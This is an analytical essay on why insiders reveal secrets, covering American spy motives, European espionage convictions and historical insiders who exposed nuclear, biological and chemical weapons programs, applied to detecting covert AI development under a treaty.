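The proportion of people motivated by money was only slightly lower after 1990 than before 1980. It did fall a long way from the 1980s, but that decade was unusual. Most of the decline that Herbig reports between the earliest and latest groups arises because the coders recorded an average of 1.5 motives per person for the earliest group and 2.0 for the latest, which makes each motive a smaller share of the total. Disgruntlement also seems to decline as a share of motives, but the proportion of people who felt it rose slightly.

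The average spy may really have had more mixed motives after 1990, but the coders may also have had more to read. A spy the FBI caught in 2008 might have left emails, a video and long newspaper profiles, while a clerk it caught in 1955 might have left only a few paragraphs. More material makes it easier for a coder to find a second or third motive.

Recognition and ingratiation grew most as motives in relative terms, but in the latest group recognition was the strong motive for only one person and ingratiation for only seven. They usually accompany another motive, as they did for Bergersen.

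Herbig's 2008 figure for divided loyalties needs the same care. She wrote that 57 percent of Americans who spied since 1990 did so solely from divided loyalties, but that percentage is eight of the 14 people who had only one motive. Those eight are 22 percent of all 37 people who had begun since 1990. Divided loyalties were the only or main motive for 17 of the 37, or 46 percent, which is how The Washington Times (2008) reported the finding. The newspaper also included Herbig's warning that the 11 cases since 2000 were too few to reveal a trend.

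A verifier deciding whether to offer money would want to know how many insiders care about money at all, so the figure by person is more useful for that decision. The strong-motive figures are a better guide to which motives were decisive, although they depend more on the coder's judgment.

### Payment and first contact

Most Americans who began spying since 1990 were not paid for it. Herbig reports that 34 of the 50 for whom payment is known, or 68 percent, received nothing. Payment is unknown for another 17, so the true figure could be anywhere from 51 percent, if all of them were paid, to 76 percent, if none were. Four people who began before 1990 became millionaires from spying, and nobody has done so since.

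A spy who went unpaid may still have wanted money. Across all three groups, 94 people received nothing. The authorities stopped 46 of them before they could deliver anything, and another 24 acted from ideology or divided loyalties and did not seek payment. Some of the remaining 24 may have wanted money but had a customer who was unwilling to pay.

The figures on payment also changed between editions. In the 2008 edition, it appeared that nobody who began spying after 2000 had been paid, and 81 percent of those who began since 1990 had received nothing. Herbig's dataset ended in mid-2007. Within two years, the FBI had arrested both of Kuo's sources, and a hidden camera had filmed Kuo putting a bundle of cash into Bergersen's shirt pocket.

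Of the 66 people since 1990 for whom Herbig has information on how they started spying, 39 (59 percent) volunteered. Friends recruited eight and relatives recruited three. Foreign intelligence services recruited the other 16, or 24 percent, compared with 39 percent of the people who began before 1980. Of the volunteers since 1990, 13 contacted an embassy and six used the internet.

The true share of volunteers is probably lower, because someone who telephones an embassy may be using a line that the FBI has tapped, while a recruit has a professional to help him stay hidden. Even so, if the staff of a covert AI program behaved similarly, many disclosures would come from people the verifier had never approached, and some of those people would have been encouraged by a friend or relative. Being easy to find would then matter more for the verifier than being good at picking out likely informants.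 The comparison is weak in one respect, because the staff of a secret laboratory might be far less free to walk up to a foreign embassy than Americans were.

### Why divided loyalties became more common

Divided loyalties became roughly twice as common as a strong motive between the 1980s and the period since 1990. They also nearly doubled in the count by person, so the increase doesn't depend on the unit of counting. Herbig suggests the figure rose because travel and the internet make it easier to keep up ties abroad, more people with foreign ties hold jobs with access to secrets, and the database now covers more kinds of offense.

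Her citizenship figures allow a rough test of how much foreign birth matters. Naturalized citizens made up 22 percent of the people who began to spy before 1980 and 34 percent of those who began since 1990. In the later group, 17 of the 23 naturalized citizens had divided loyalties among their motives, compared with 13 of the 44 people born in the United States. But the share of American-born spies with that motive also doubled, from 15 percent before 1980 to 30 percent since 1990.

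Divided loyalties were a motive for 25 percent of spies before 1980 and 45 percent after 1990. By one estimate, the growing share of naturalized citizens among spies explains less than a third of that rise. If that share had stayed at 22 percent, and divided loyalties had been as common within each citizenship group as they actually were after 1990, the later figure would still have been about 39 percent. Herbig reaches a similar conclusion in more general terms. The numbers are small, though, and coders may be quicker to see divided loyalties in someone who was born abroad.

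The effect of the wider range of offenses is harder to test. Almost everyone in the older groups committed what Herbig calls classic espionage, passing national defense secrets to a foreign government. The 2017 report adds leaks, acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government, breaking export controls on defense technology, and economic espionage, which is stealing trade secrets for a foreign power. Prosecutors have charged far more people as foreign agents since 2001. Herbig thinks this may be because the espionage laws require stricter proof of what the accused knew and intended. Some of these agents collected public information or watched immigrant communities, which a person attached to another country might do without having access to secrets.

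Economic espionage can't explain the rise in divided loyalties as a motive, because Herbig puts nobody who began since 1990 in that category. She lists 11 people only as foreign agents and four only as export violators. Another seven leaked information, but she also counts them under classic espionage. Removing the 15 who did not commit classic espionage leaves 52 people. If all 15 had divided loyalties as their strong motive, the share among the 52 would be 17 percent, and there would have been no rise. If none of the 15 did, the share would be 46 percent.

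The 2008 edition helps narrow this wide range. It had a smaller proportion of the new kinds of offense, but divided loyalties was already the strong motive for 46 percent of people who had begun since 1990. By 2017 this group had grown by 30 people, and the count had risen by 15 for money and by seven for divided loyalties. The share for divided loyalties therefore fell as Herbig included more kinds of offense, so the new categories seem unlikely to have produced most of the rise. The test is imperfect because the 2008 edition already contained some foreign-agent cases.

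A change in who received the secrets probably contributed. Before 1980, 83 percent of attempts to pass information went to the Soviet Union or its allies in Eastern Europe. Since 1990, Russia and Eastern Europe have accounted for 13 percent, Asian countries for 29 percent, the Middle East for 20 percent and Latin America, mostly Cuba, for 14 percent. After the 1940s few Americans felt much loyalty to the Soviet Union, and a person loyal to the Philippines or Taiwan had less reason to pass secrets to Moscow. As more governments sought American secrets, people had more opportunity to act on their ties to those countries.

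### The spies who are missing

These figures cover only spies who were discovered, and spies with some motives may be easier to discover than others. The 2017 edition counts six more people who began spying before 1990 than the 2008 edition does. In the strong-motive table, all six appear under divided loyalties, while the pre-1990 counts for money, disgruntlement and every other motive did not change.

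Some spies were caught only decades after they began. Walter Kendall Myers and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba without pay for three decades until the FBI arrested them in 2009. Ben-Ami Kadish, an Army engineer, took classified documents home between 1979 and 1985 so that an Israeli official could photograph them. The FBI arrested him in 2008, when he was in his eighties.

Six cases are not many, and the coders may have reclassified other people in the meantime. But the pattern is what we would expect if people who spy out of loyalty are harder to catch. They don't have to explain extra cash or negotiate with strangers who may be FBI agents. If this is right, money is overrepresented as a motive among known spies, and the share of the latest group motivated by divided loyalties may grow as investigators find more people who began spying in the 1990s and 2000s.

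Late discovery also affects another of Herbig's findings. She reports, as good news for counterintelligence, that only 18 percent of people who began since 1990 spied for five years or more, compared with 37 percent of those who began before 1980. Some of this decline may be real, but a person who began in 2012 could not have spied for five years by 2015, and anyone who has spied undetected since 1995 is not in the database.

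The sources may also overstate the role of money. Reporters and prosecutors can document a payment more easily than a belief, so a coder who reads only their accounts will see the payment more clearly. Spies' own accounts may understate it. Herbig notes that many spies, and not only those with divided loyalties, explained that they were merely trying to help someone. This may be true, but helping is also easier to admit to than betrayal.

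Some of the differences between periods may be due to chance. Herbig only compares frequencies, because she thinks the numbers are too small for anything more sophisticated, but a simple calculation gives some idea of which changes are worth explaining. If each group were a random sample, the fall in money as a strong motive from 44 percent before 1980 to 37 percent since 1990 would be less than one standard error, which is the typical size of a difference due to luck alone. The fall from 63 percent in the 1980s to 37 percent since 1990 would be more than three standard errors. The real uncertainty is larger, because the groups depend on whom the FBI caught and whom prosecutors decided to charge. We can be fairly confident that money was unusually common as a motive among the spies caught in the 1980s, but much less confident that it was less common after 1990 than before 1980.

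### Convicted spies in Europe

European studies offer a partial check on the American figures. Jonsson (2024), in *Espionage by Europeans*, analyzed court convictions between 2010 and 2021 in NATO or EU countries, because most earlier research consisted of single cases, mainly from English-speaking countries. He and Jakob Gustafsson had already studied the same period at the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI). They found 62 people in publicly known cases of infiltration or insider espionage, according to FOI's *Threat of spies is increasing in Europe* (2022). Courts had convicted 42 of them, so a study that counts only convictions would leave out about a third.

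FOI published a larger study in 2026, on 70 people whom courts in 20 European countries convicted of espionage between 2008 and 2024. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *Espionage in Europe becomes more complex*, the researchers used public sources and interviews with prosecutors and journalists. Russia was behind 47 of the cases, and China came second with six. The motives were money, ideology, pressure and dissatisfaction with an employer, much as in the Cold War. About a third of the spies worked with someone else, such as a partner or colleague.

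More than half of the 70 received money, according to Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe*. The website Breached.company gives the number as 41, which would be 59 percent. In the American database, only 16 of the 50 people since 1990 for whom it is known whether they were paid received anything. The two datasets include different kinds of cases, so this gap does not show that Europeans are more motivated by money. The American figures include many people whom the FBI stopped before they had delivered anything, while the European ones include people whom a handler paid to do a single job, such as photographing a port or a railway line. Elina Elveborg Lindskog, who led the study, said the capture of some of these recruits would not trouble the state that hired them. Handlers also pay people who have other reasons for spying, so a payment does not establish a motive.

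The mix of motives seems to vary by region. According to Breached.company's summary, ideology is stronger in the Baltic states, where Russian services appeal to Russian speakers and to nostalgia for the Soviet Union, while money and personal dissatisfaction matter more in Western Europe. The three Baltic states account for 32 of the 70 convictions, and Estonia, one of the smallest countries in the European Union, accounts for 19. Western Europe's low numbers may mean that its security services were focused on other threats. If Germany and France pursued spies as hard as Estonia does, the European average would probably shift toward money without any change in why people spy.

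Experts also disagree about what the cases mean. Tom Røseth, a Norwegian intelligence scholar who commented on the study for Science Norway, thinks money and the thrill of being involved matter most, and ideology matters less because Russia has little political appeal. This is more plausible for Norway than for Estonia. He also points out that many countries' laws date from a time when the police almost had to catch a spy in the act. Spies who now send files through encrypted apps are therefore very hard to convict, and they may differ from the people who end up in court.

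Coercion still occurs in European cases, though it has nearly disappeared from the American data. One Estonian officer reportedly began spying after Russian agents threatened him with a false rape accusation. Røseth adds that people in Ukraine with family in Russia often come under pressure to cooperate. Foreign services can more easily coerce people who have relatives within their reach or who travel to their territory, and fewer Americans are in either position.

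### People who work inside closed states

The people in these datasets mostly betrayed open societies. None of the studies covers someone who, like Tolkachev, spied on a closed one, and Herbig explicitly excludes people who spy for the United States. If a covert AI program were in a country with a powerful security service and no free press, the percentages would probably be a poor guide to its staff.

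We can guess at some of the differences. Many of the Americans with divided loyalties had family or other ties in the country they helped. Tolkachev had none in the United States, so a verifier would need a different appeal for someone like him. Americans who admired Cuba or Israel could also travel there, and a few spies who feared arrest defected. For a scientist who cannot leave, a way out for the whole family may be worth more than any payment. Money may be less attractive if spending it would draw attention. Coercion could also keep insiders quiet, since a government can threaten relatives under its control.

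Published cases from closed states would have different gaps from American ones. American courts usually try spies in public, and reporters write about them at length. A closed state can try a spy in secret, and the foreign service that received the information may have good reasons to stay silent for decades. The cases that become known are likely to be those that one side wanted to publicize, such as that of a defector whose story embarrassed his former government.

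The PERSEREC figures would be a better guide if the cheating state were the United States. Even then, the closest match to people who expose a broken promise is probably the seven people Herbig classes as leakers, which is too few to give useful percentages.

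## Insiders who exposed secret weapons programs

Few of the spies in PERSEREC's database set out to expose something their own government was building and denied having. The best-known insiders who did worked on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Between 1986 and 1995, insiders exposed secret work in Israel, Taiwan, the Soviet Union (twice) and Iraq. They took their information to newspapers, intelligence services and United Nations inspectors, with very different results.

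### Vanunu and the newspaper

Mordechai Vanunu was a technician at Dimona, Israel's nuclear plant in the Negev desert. He spent nearly ten years in Machon 2, an underground bunker that made components for bombs. *Revealed* (Hounam, 1986) reported in the London Sunday Times that the factory had been producing atomic warheads for 20 years, while Israel neither confirmed nor denied having any.

Vanunu had sworn an oath of secrecy, but he smuggled a camera into the plant and shot two rolls of film. He left the job, carried the film through Asia in his backpack and stopped in Sydney, where he converted to Christianity and told members of an Anglican church group about his work. A freelance journalist he met there began offering the story to newspapers. The Sunday Times flew Vanunu to England. According to Democracy Now!'s *Israeli Nuclear Whistleblower Mordechai Vanunu*, British scientists who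 knew about nuclear weapons checked his photographs and facts there.

Mordechai Vanunu has given different reasons at different times for exposing Israel's nuclear program. At his closed trial he testified that he had wanted to force the government to put the program under closer scrutiny, according to court records that Israel later released and JTA, a Jewish news agency, described. After leaving prison in 2004 he told the journalist Amy Goodman, in an interview published by CounterPunch (2004), that he acted because the authorities "were lying, cheating". He told a television program that he had been trying to save Israel from "a new Holocaust", as The Independent reported. In a later interview, covered in The Jerusalem Post's *Vanunu tells Channel 2*, he said his politics had moved gradually to the left while he worked at Dimona. Democracy Now!'s *Mordechai Vanunu and Israel's Nuke Program*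 dates his first thoughts of going public to Israel's invasion of Lebanon in 1982.

These statements are compatible, but a man on trial for treason has good reason to say he wanted public scrutiny. His conduct partly supports him. He took the photographs while he still worked at the plant, so he was at least considering disclosure before he left, and Democracy Now! reports that he neither asked for nor received any money.

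Vanunu may also have had a grievance. According to Hounam's *Mordechai Vanunu*, a later recollection, he became disillusioned and left. But according to Wemoral's *Mordechai Vanunu spent 18 years in prison for exposing Israel's bomb*, a less reliable account, the plant laid him off in October 1985. If the layoff came before he went public, resentment could have helped turn a private objection into a public one, though it can't explain why he had already taken the pictures.

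A Mossad agent persuaded Vanunu to fly from London to Rome, where Israeli agents drugged and abducted him on September 30, 1986, five days before the newspaper published his evidence. A court convicted him of treason and espionage and sentenced him to 18 years. JTA's *Vanunu Sentenced to 18 Years for Treason, Espionage* reports that the sentence was considered lenient, since each count carried a possible life sentence, and that the judges took into account his cooperation and solitary confinement. In Eurozine's *Mordechai Vanunu*, Hounam suspects that without the publicity over Vanunu's disappearance, Israel would have tried him in secret and only his family would have known what had happened.

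Analysts concluded from Vanunu's material that Israel had between 100 and 200 nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Vanunu Released From Prison* (2004). No inspection followed. Israel had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so the program Vanunu exposed did not violate it, and no outside body had the authority to act on his disclosure.

### Chang and the CIA

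Taiwan had joined the NPT, and in 1977 it secretly agreed with the United States to restrict its nuclear work. But by the 1980s it was building a hidden plant to separate plutonium. It stopped short of making a bomb, aiming to be able to produce one within three to six months of an order. In Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, the nuclear analyst David Albright says Taiwan's cover stories about civil research were so good that American officials didn't know how to get past them.

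Colonel Chang Hsien-yi was deputy director of the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research, which did much of the work. The army had sent him to the United States for training, and he told Cheung that he and the other students knew they were there to learn how to build weapons and were "kind of excited". In 1969 or 1970, while he was at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, a man who claimed to work for a company interested in nuclear power invited him to lunch. Chang declined, and learned only years later that the man was from the CIA.

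In 1980 the CIA approached Chang again during another trip to the United States, and this time he agreed to talk. Cheung writes that he did occasional tasks before becoming a regular informant in 1984. Chang's oral history, as Lo and Chung report in *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China*, dates the first contact to 1982. Either way, he was passing information by the mid-1980s, in meetings every two or three months near a night market in Taipei. He described purchases and the contents of official meetings, and photographed sensitive documents.

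Chang's main explanation is that he feared a war. China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, had threatened to use force if Taiwan acquired nuclear weapons, and Chang believed him. He also thought that ambitious politicians or generals in Taiwan might use the bomb, and that Chinese people on the two sides of the strait should not kill one another. But in BBC's *The man who helped prevent a nuclear crisis*, he said the most important reason he agreed was that the Americans had gone to great lengths to assure him that he would be safe.

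Parts of his account don't fit together. According to the BBC article, he began to question the program after the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986, but by then he had been talking to the CIA for at least two years. Cheung's version, in which the accident strengthened a view he already held, is more plausible. In his 1988 resignation letter, he named Taiwan's opposition party, the Democratic Progressive Party, among five reasons for leaving. Asked about this in 2017, he said he was surprised at himself, because he had been worried about ambitious politicians of any party, the Taipei Times (2017) reported. The letter may not be a reliable guide to his motives, since a colonel about to flee with the CIA's help would be unlikely to put his real reasons in writing. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2017) suggested that he was rationalizing his defection.

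Chang does not oppose nuclear weapons in every case. *The New Formosa Strait Crisis and Nuclear Weapons* (Taipei Times, 2021), by a retired American diplomat, quotes the oral history in which Chang argues that a leader who cares about national survival needs a bargaining chip that can intimidate foreign powers. Chang seems to have objected to this particular program, under these leaders and given China's threat.

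The CIA chose when Chang left. American officials believed his information had become so specific that Taiwanese intelligence could identify him as the source, according to The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019). President Chiang Ching-kuo was also dying, and Washington feared that the army's hawkish chief of staff, Hau Pei-tsun, would take over. In January 1988 Chang sent his wife and three children on holiday to Japan and left the next day with a passport supplied by the CIA. His wife knew nothing of his spying until a woman in Tokyo handed her a letter.

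Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) noted Taiwanese newspaper reports that Chang had taken confidential blueprints. Chang says he carried no documents out and that the Americans already had all the evidence and needed him to corroborate it. Albright likewise stresses that Chang helped give Washington evidence Taiwan could not deny. Within weeks the United States pressed Taiwan to stop building the plutonium plant and to shut its largest research reactor. Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program* describes 50 trucks filling the plant with concrete, using most of the island's daily production.

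Chang settled in Idaho and worked at a national laboratory there until 2013. Taiwan's arrest warrant expired in 2000, but he has never gone back, and his parents died without seeing him again. His case is the closest precedent for what designers of AI agreements have in mind, because a state was secretly breaking its commitments and the recipient of his information had both the will and the power to make it stop. He also did the least of these insiders to initiate contact, since the CIA had telephoned him about ten years before he agreed to talk.

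### Two Soviet biologists

In April 1974, two years after signing the treaty that bans biological weapons, the Soviet Union created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories that developed such weapons. Vladimir Pasechnik ran one of its institutes in Leningrad. In October 1989, on a business trip to Paris, he contacted the British embassy and defected.

Pasechnik lost his parents and many other relatives in the German siege of Leningrad, and had gone into science hoping to make medicines. He told the British officials who questioned him that the weapons work horrified him and that he wanted the West to help stop it. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat manager who knew him, recalls a gloomy conversation in his 1999 memoir, *Biohazard*. Not long before the trip on which he defected, Pasechnik doubted whether he had achieved what he wanted and expected his superiors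 to make him retire soon. Both accounts may be true, and the trip gave him the chance to act on either feeling.

Pasechnik could describe, from inside knowledge rather than a stack of files, a program about ten times larger than Western intelligence had suspected. Britain and the United States kept this secret and pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in private. In January 1991 American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites, but their hosts had cleaned up beforehand and obstructed them. The program continued after foreign governments learned of it. Pasechnik lived and worked in England until he died in 2001.

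One of the hosts was Alibek, then Biopreparat's first deputy director. He had managed projects to turn diseases such as glanders and Marburg fever into weapons, and he believed that the Americans were secretly doing the same. In December 1991 he joined a return visit to the United States and saw derelict or converted facilities. He writes that this destroyed his justification for the work. He resigned early in 1992, was placed under surveillance, and left with his family for the United States that year. He confirmed what Pasechnik had said and added a great deal.

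His memoir is the main source for his motives, and he wrote it for American readers, some of whom he was advising. He may also have had other motives, since his country had just collapsed, he was a Kazakh in a Russian-dominated institution, and his expertise was valuable abroad. He later worked in American biodefense, and some scientists think he exaggerated the more alarming Soviet achievements. None of this disproves his account of the visit, which would explain why he left when he did and not years earlier.

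### Mirzayanov's two articles

Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist, spent 26 years at the Moscow institute that developed Soviet chemical weapons. His job was to protect its secrets by measuring traces of chemicals outside the buildings, to make sure foreign spies couldn't detect what it was making. He found toxic substances at many times the safe level, but managers did little about his warnings.

The Soviet Union was negotiating a worldwide ban on chemical weapons while the institute where the chemist Vil Mirzayanov worked was developing Novichok, a new family of nerve agents. In 1991 the government gave a Lenin Prize to the leaders of this work, which Mirzayanov describes as a turning point. He had already left the Communist Party and joined the democratic movement. In October he published an article in a Moscow newspaper accusing the generals of deceit, and the institute dismissed him a few months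 later. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, published a more explicit article, this time about the new agents. He also talked to an American reporter.

He says he wanted to stop the deception and make sure the coming treaty covered the new weapons. He had also quarreled with his managers, first about pollution and then about losing his job. But the first article preceded his dismissal, so the dismissal can at most explain why he went further in the second.

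Neither article gave a formula, and Mirzayanov offered his long service as evidence instead. The security service arrested him in October 1992 and held him briefly. Prosecutors took him to a closed trial in 1994, jailed him again, and then dropped the case after protests at home and abroad. The charge of revealing state secrets supported his story, since it implied there was a secret to reveal. He later moved to the United States.

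The disclosure had little effect on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993 with no Novichok agents on its lists of controlled chemicals. Member states added them only in 2019, after a Novichok attack on the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England.

### Hussein Kamel

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons industries, including the effort to hide weapons work from UN inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War. In August 1995 he defected, driving to Jordan with his brother and their wives, who were Saddam's daughters. He publicly called for the overthrow of the government and seems to have hoped to lead its replacement. The more immediate reason for his defection was a struggle with Saddam's violent son Uday, who was taking over parts of Kamel's business empire, and Kamel had reason to fear for his life. Nobody has made a strong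 case that he acted out of conscience.

Later that month he spoke to the heads of the UN and nuclear inspection teams in Amman. He described the weapons programs and said that he had ordered the destruction of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons after the war. Officials who cited his defection as proof of Iraqi deceit rarely mentioned the destruction. American searches after the 2003 invasion found that his claim was essentially true. The informant known as Curveball had meanwhile invented stories about mobile germ factories.

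Hussein Kamel's departure produced more evidence than his testimony did. Iraqi officials could not know what he would say, so they hurried to confess first. Before his interview, they led inspectors to a chicken farm with boxes containing more than half a million pages of documents, which they blamed him for hiding. Iraq admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and that it had made a crash effort in 1990 and 1991 to build a nuclear weapon. In July, before he left, inspectors had already forced Iraq to admit that it had made biological agents.

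Hussein Kamel found no support among Iraqi exiles, and his hosts tired of him. In February 1996 he accepted a promise of pardon and went home. Three days later, members of his own clan killed him and his brother.

| Insider and job | Stated motive | Other evident motives | Trigger | Recipient and proof | What followed | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanunu, plant technician | End official lying; warn the public | Left-wing politics; possibly a layoff | Leaving Dimona and settling abroad | Newspaper; photographs | Worldwide publicity, no inspection | Abduction, 18-year sentence |
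| Chang, deputy director | Prevent war with China | Promise of safety; long CIA interest | Second CIA approach | CIA; photographed documents, testimony | Taiwan closed the program | Resettled in Idaho |
| Pasechnik, institute director | Horror at the work | Discontent with his career | Trip to Paris | Britain; detailed testimony | Private pressure, site visits | Settled in England |
| Alibek, first deputy director | Learned the US had no such program | Soviet collapse; surveillance; prospects abroad | Visit to the US, then resignation | United States; detailed testimony | Confirmed and widened Pasechnik's account | Career in US biodefense |
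| Mirzayanov, chemist | Expose deceit before a treaty | Quarrel with managers | Prize for the weapon's makers | Russian press; his own testimony | Publicity, no change to the treaty's lists | Prison, dropped charges, emigration |
| Hussein Kamel, minister | Replace Saddam | Fear of Uday; ambition | Family power struggle | UN inspectors, foreign services; testimony | Iraq released a huge archive | Killed after returning |

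### Conscience and what came with it

Five of these six people gave a moral or public reason for what they did, and only Hussein Kamel's reasons look wholly personal. In the American spy cases, by contrast, money was the most common strong motive. But we should discount the figure of five somewhat, because most of the statements were made years later, when the speaker had a reputation to defend.

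The timing of the disclosures suggests that conscience was not enough by itself, since we would otherwise expect at least some of the five to have spoken sooner. All of them had worked on weapons for years before they objected to anyone outside: Vanunu for most of a decade, Mirzayanov for more than two. Pasechnik joined Biopreparat at about the time it began and left after 15 years. Each person's situation had usually changed shortly before the disclosure. Vanunu had left his job and his country, Pasechnik was in Paris, Alibek had resigned, and Mirzayanov lived in a state that was losing the power to silence him.

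Grievance and fear are present in most of the cases but can't fully explain them. Thousands of Soviet weapons scientists saw their salaries collapse in the early 1990s, and very few of them went to a newspaper or a foreign embassy. Personal gain doesn't explain why Mirzayanov published the first article, since he could have kept quiet and kept his job. So conscience probably gave four or five of the six a strong reason to consider disclosure, while a safer position or a break with their employer determined when they disclosed. The physicists who passed atomic secrets to Moscow in the 1940s also spoke of conscience, but they are a poorer comparison because they were helping another state build a weapon.

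Only Chang had a link to a foreign service before he decided to disclose. The other five came forward on their own, a higher proportion than the 59 percent of recent American spies who volunteered, but six people are too few for the difference to mean anything. Chang was also the only one who kept reporting for years from inside a working program. The others spoke from abroad, after resigning, or under a weakening government. A verifier who waits for volunteers might therefore hear mostly from people who have already left and whose knowledge is going out of date.

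The outcome depended heavily on who received the information. Chang's information reached a government that Taiwan relied on for its defense, and Hussein Kamel's defection frightened an Iraqi government already under UN inspection and sanctions. In both cases, action followed within weeks. The two men who went to the press drew the most publicity but prompted the least action, and both went to prison. Chang's critics in Taiwan still call him a traitor, but he got his family out because the people he had helped had planned for it.

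### Programs that stayed hidden

These cases are memorable because somebody talked, so judging how likely insiders are to talk also requires considering those who did not. The largest group of them worked alongside Pasechnik and Alibek. Biopreparat alone employed between 30,000 and 40,000 people, and more people worked in military laboratories. From Biopreparat's creation in 1974 until October 1989, no senior insider gave a foreign government a full account of it.

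Some evidence of the Soviet program did leak. In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores, and at least 68 people died. Reports of the epidemic reached the West within months, and American officials suspected the truth. But the Soviet authorities blamed tainted meat, the security service removed hospital records, and some Western scientists found the official story credible. The cover story lasted until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin conceded that the military was responsible. Hospital staff and bereaved families had known that something was wrong without knowing what the plant was for. An electrician at a covert AI site might similarly notice that a warehouse has too much cooling without knowing why.

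Alibek's memoir gives several reasons why people inside the program stayed silent. Managers used layers of cover stories, so many junior workers believed they were making vaccines or defending against foreign germs. The security service watched everyone, and few could travel. Pay, housing and food were better than elsewhere. Alibek's own reason is the most relevant to a treaty. When he joined, a security officer told him that the Soviet Union had signed a ban on biological weapons, and that the Americans had signed it too and were lying. He believed this for more than 15 years. Someone who believes it would see working on the banned weapon as a patriotic duty, and would think that exposing it would leave his country defenseless.

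This suggests that if the staff of a covert AI program think the other side is cheating, a verifier might remove their main excuse by giving them credible evidence that it isn't, without recruiting anyone. Alibek was convinced only after a visit in person.

South Africa's secret nuclear weapons program employed far fewer people, around 100 in the early 1980s and about 300 by the end of the decade, of whom perhaps half worked directly on the bombs. The country built six bombs from the late 1970s onward, decided in 1989 to give them up, dismantled them, and joined the NPT in July 1991. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about them only in March 1993. None of the program's workers told the public during those years. Foreign governments strongly suspected that South Africa was developing nuclear weapons, especially after a Soviet satellite spotted a test site in the Kalahari in 1977, but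 they didn't know how many it had.

Less is on record about why the South Africans kept quiet. The program chose people born in South Africa who held no other citizenship, told them only what they needed to know, and could have them prosecuted for talking. Many of them also saw their country as under siege. After the program closed, some laid-off workers reportedly threatened to reveal details unless they received compensation. Unlike the Soviet staff, the South Africans had no broken treaty to report, because their country had not joined the NPT while it was building bombs.

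The programs that Vanunu and Chang exposed were also old. The Sunday Times estimated that Israel had been making warheads for about 20 years, and Taiwan's program had run, with interruptions, for two decades. Wu Ta-you, a science adviser to President Chiang Kai-shek, argued against a Taiwanese bomb in the late 1960s. He lost the argument and did not make his objections public at the time.

An insider may have disclosed a program even if it was never publicly exposed. Albright's institute concluded that Chang, contrary to a long-held assumption, was not an American spy in the 1970s, so another source was probably informing the United States then. Intelligence services protect such sources by never mentioning them. The public record therefore omits both successful secret disclosures and programs that nobody has ever exposed, and it is hard to say which omission is larger. Any estimate of how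 often insiders disclose has to account for both.

### How AI work differs

Weapons programs produce physical objects: an inspector can visit a plutonium plant, a country can fill it with concrete, and scientists could compare Vanunu's photographs with what they knew of bomb-making. A forbidden AI model is a file, and the data center that trained it may look much like one doing permitted work. An insider could still reveal a location where the verifier could then find undeclared chips. But an insider who reported a secret training run in a declared data center, or a small research project on one server, would need logs, code or testimony as support, and the program's staff could delete the logs and code in an afternoon. Corroboration, which was Chang's main contribution, would probably be harder to provide and more valuable than it is for weapons programs.

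Covert AI work also lacks the stigma of germ weapons and poison gas. By the 1970s, most people regarded those weapons with disgust, and international law had condemned their use since 1925, so Soviet scientists needed a story to justify working on them. An AI researcher in a covert program might be doing what she did openly, and with public admiration, a year before the treaty. She may be convinced that advanced AI is dangerous, but she would have to reach that view without a taboo shared by her family and neighbors. If so, fewer insiders would feel that they were hiding something shameful. This might change once a treaty had been in force for decades, but a state would be most tempted to cheat in the early years.

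AI researchers are probably easier for foreign intelligence services to reach than weapons insiders were. Nearly all the weapons insiders worked for the state, many as officers, and needed permission to travel. AI researchers mostly work for companies, change jobs often, and have former colleagues in other countries. A government could reduce these differences by moving its covert program into a military laboratory and restricting travel, but it would be harder to undo the contacts its researchers had already made. Chang was a trainee in Tennessee when the CIA first invited him to lunch. He declined, but the Americans already knew who he was when he later had reasons to cooperate.

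## Money

Money was the most common strong motive among American spies, but it explains little about why insiders exposed weapons programs. Vanunu asked for no money, and none of the other five seems to have talked mainly to get paid. A reward for exposing a covert AI program would therefore rely on a motive that has usually led people to sell secrets to a foreign government or a business rival.

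### From need to dependence

People who sell secrets usually start because of debt or ambition. Someone offers to pay them, or they go looking for a buyer. After the first payment they may come to rely on the income, and they also have a crime to hide.

James Fondren, one of the two Defense Department employees whom Tai Shen Kuo paid, went through these steps slowly. He had just retired from the Air Force and was trying to start a consulting business when he met Kuo at a Louisiana country club in the late 1990s. According to Herbig, Kuo suggested that he write opinion papers for a friend in Hong Kong, and soon took him to China, where the three of them played golf. The friend worked for the Chinese government. Fondren's business never found another client. In 2001 he returned to a government job and regained his top secret clearance. The friend pressed Kuo for better material, and some of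 Fondren's papers came to include classified information. Fondren earned between $24,000 and $45,000 for 30 papers over 11 years. A court sentenced him to three years in prison.

Companies lose secrets in a similar way. *Insider Theft of Intellectual Property Inside the United States* (Collins, Spooner and colleagues, 2013) describes a senior research engineer who went to the country of his birth to give a lecture and received an offer of consulting work there. Over more than five years, the foreign organization paid him more than $150,000 for trade secrets worth an estimated $45 million or more, or roughly a third of one percent of their value. It hid part of the money as payments to relatives.

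Some sellers never find a buyer. Brian Regan, an Air Force sergeant at the agency that runs American spy satellites, owed more than $100,000 on credit cards. He drafted a letter offering secrets to Saddam Hussein for $13 million, but the FBI arrested him in 2001 before he had sold anything. Other sellers deal with undercover FBI agents. Herbig counts at least ten Americans since 1990 who handed over information in hotel or motel rooms, which she links to the FBI's practice of recording its sting operations there. A cheating state's security service could likewise pose as the verifier, and a well-advertised reward would make the disguise more convincing.

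### Debt and self-respect

The CIA officer Aldrich Ames was in debt and going through a divorce when he asked the KGB for $50,000, which he thought would clear what he owed. The KGB paid him. If debt had been his only reason, he could have stopped there, but he went on to name the CIA's Soviet agents and kept spying until the FBI arrested him in 1994. He received more than $2 million and paid cash for a $540,000 house.

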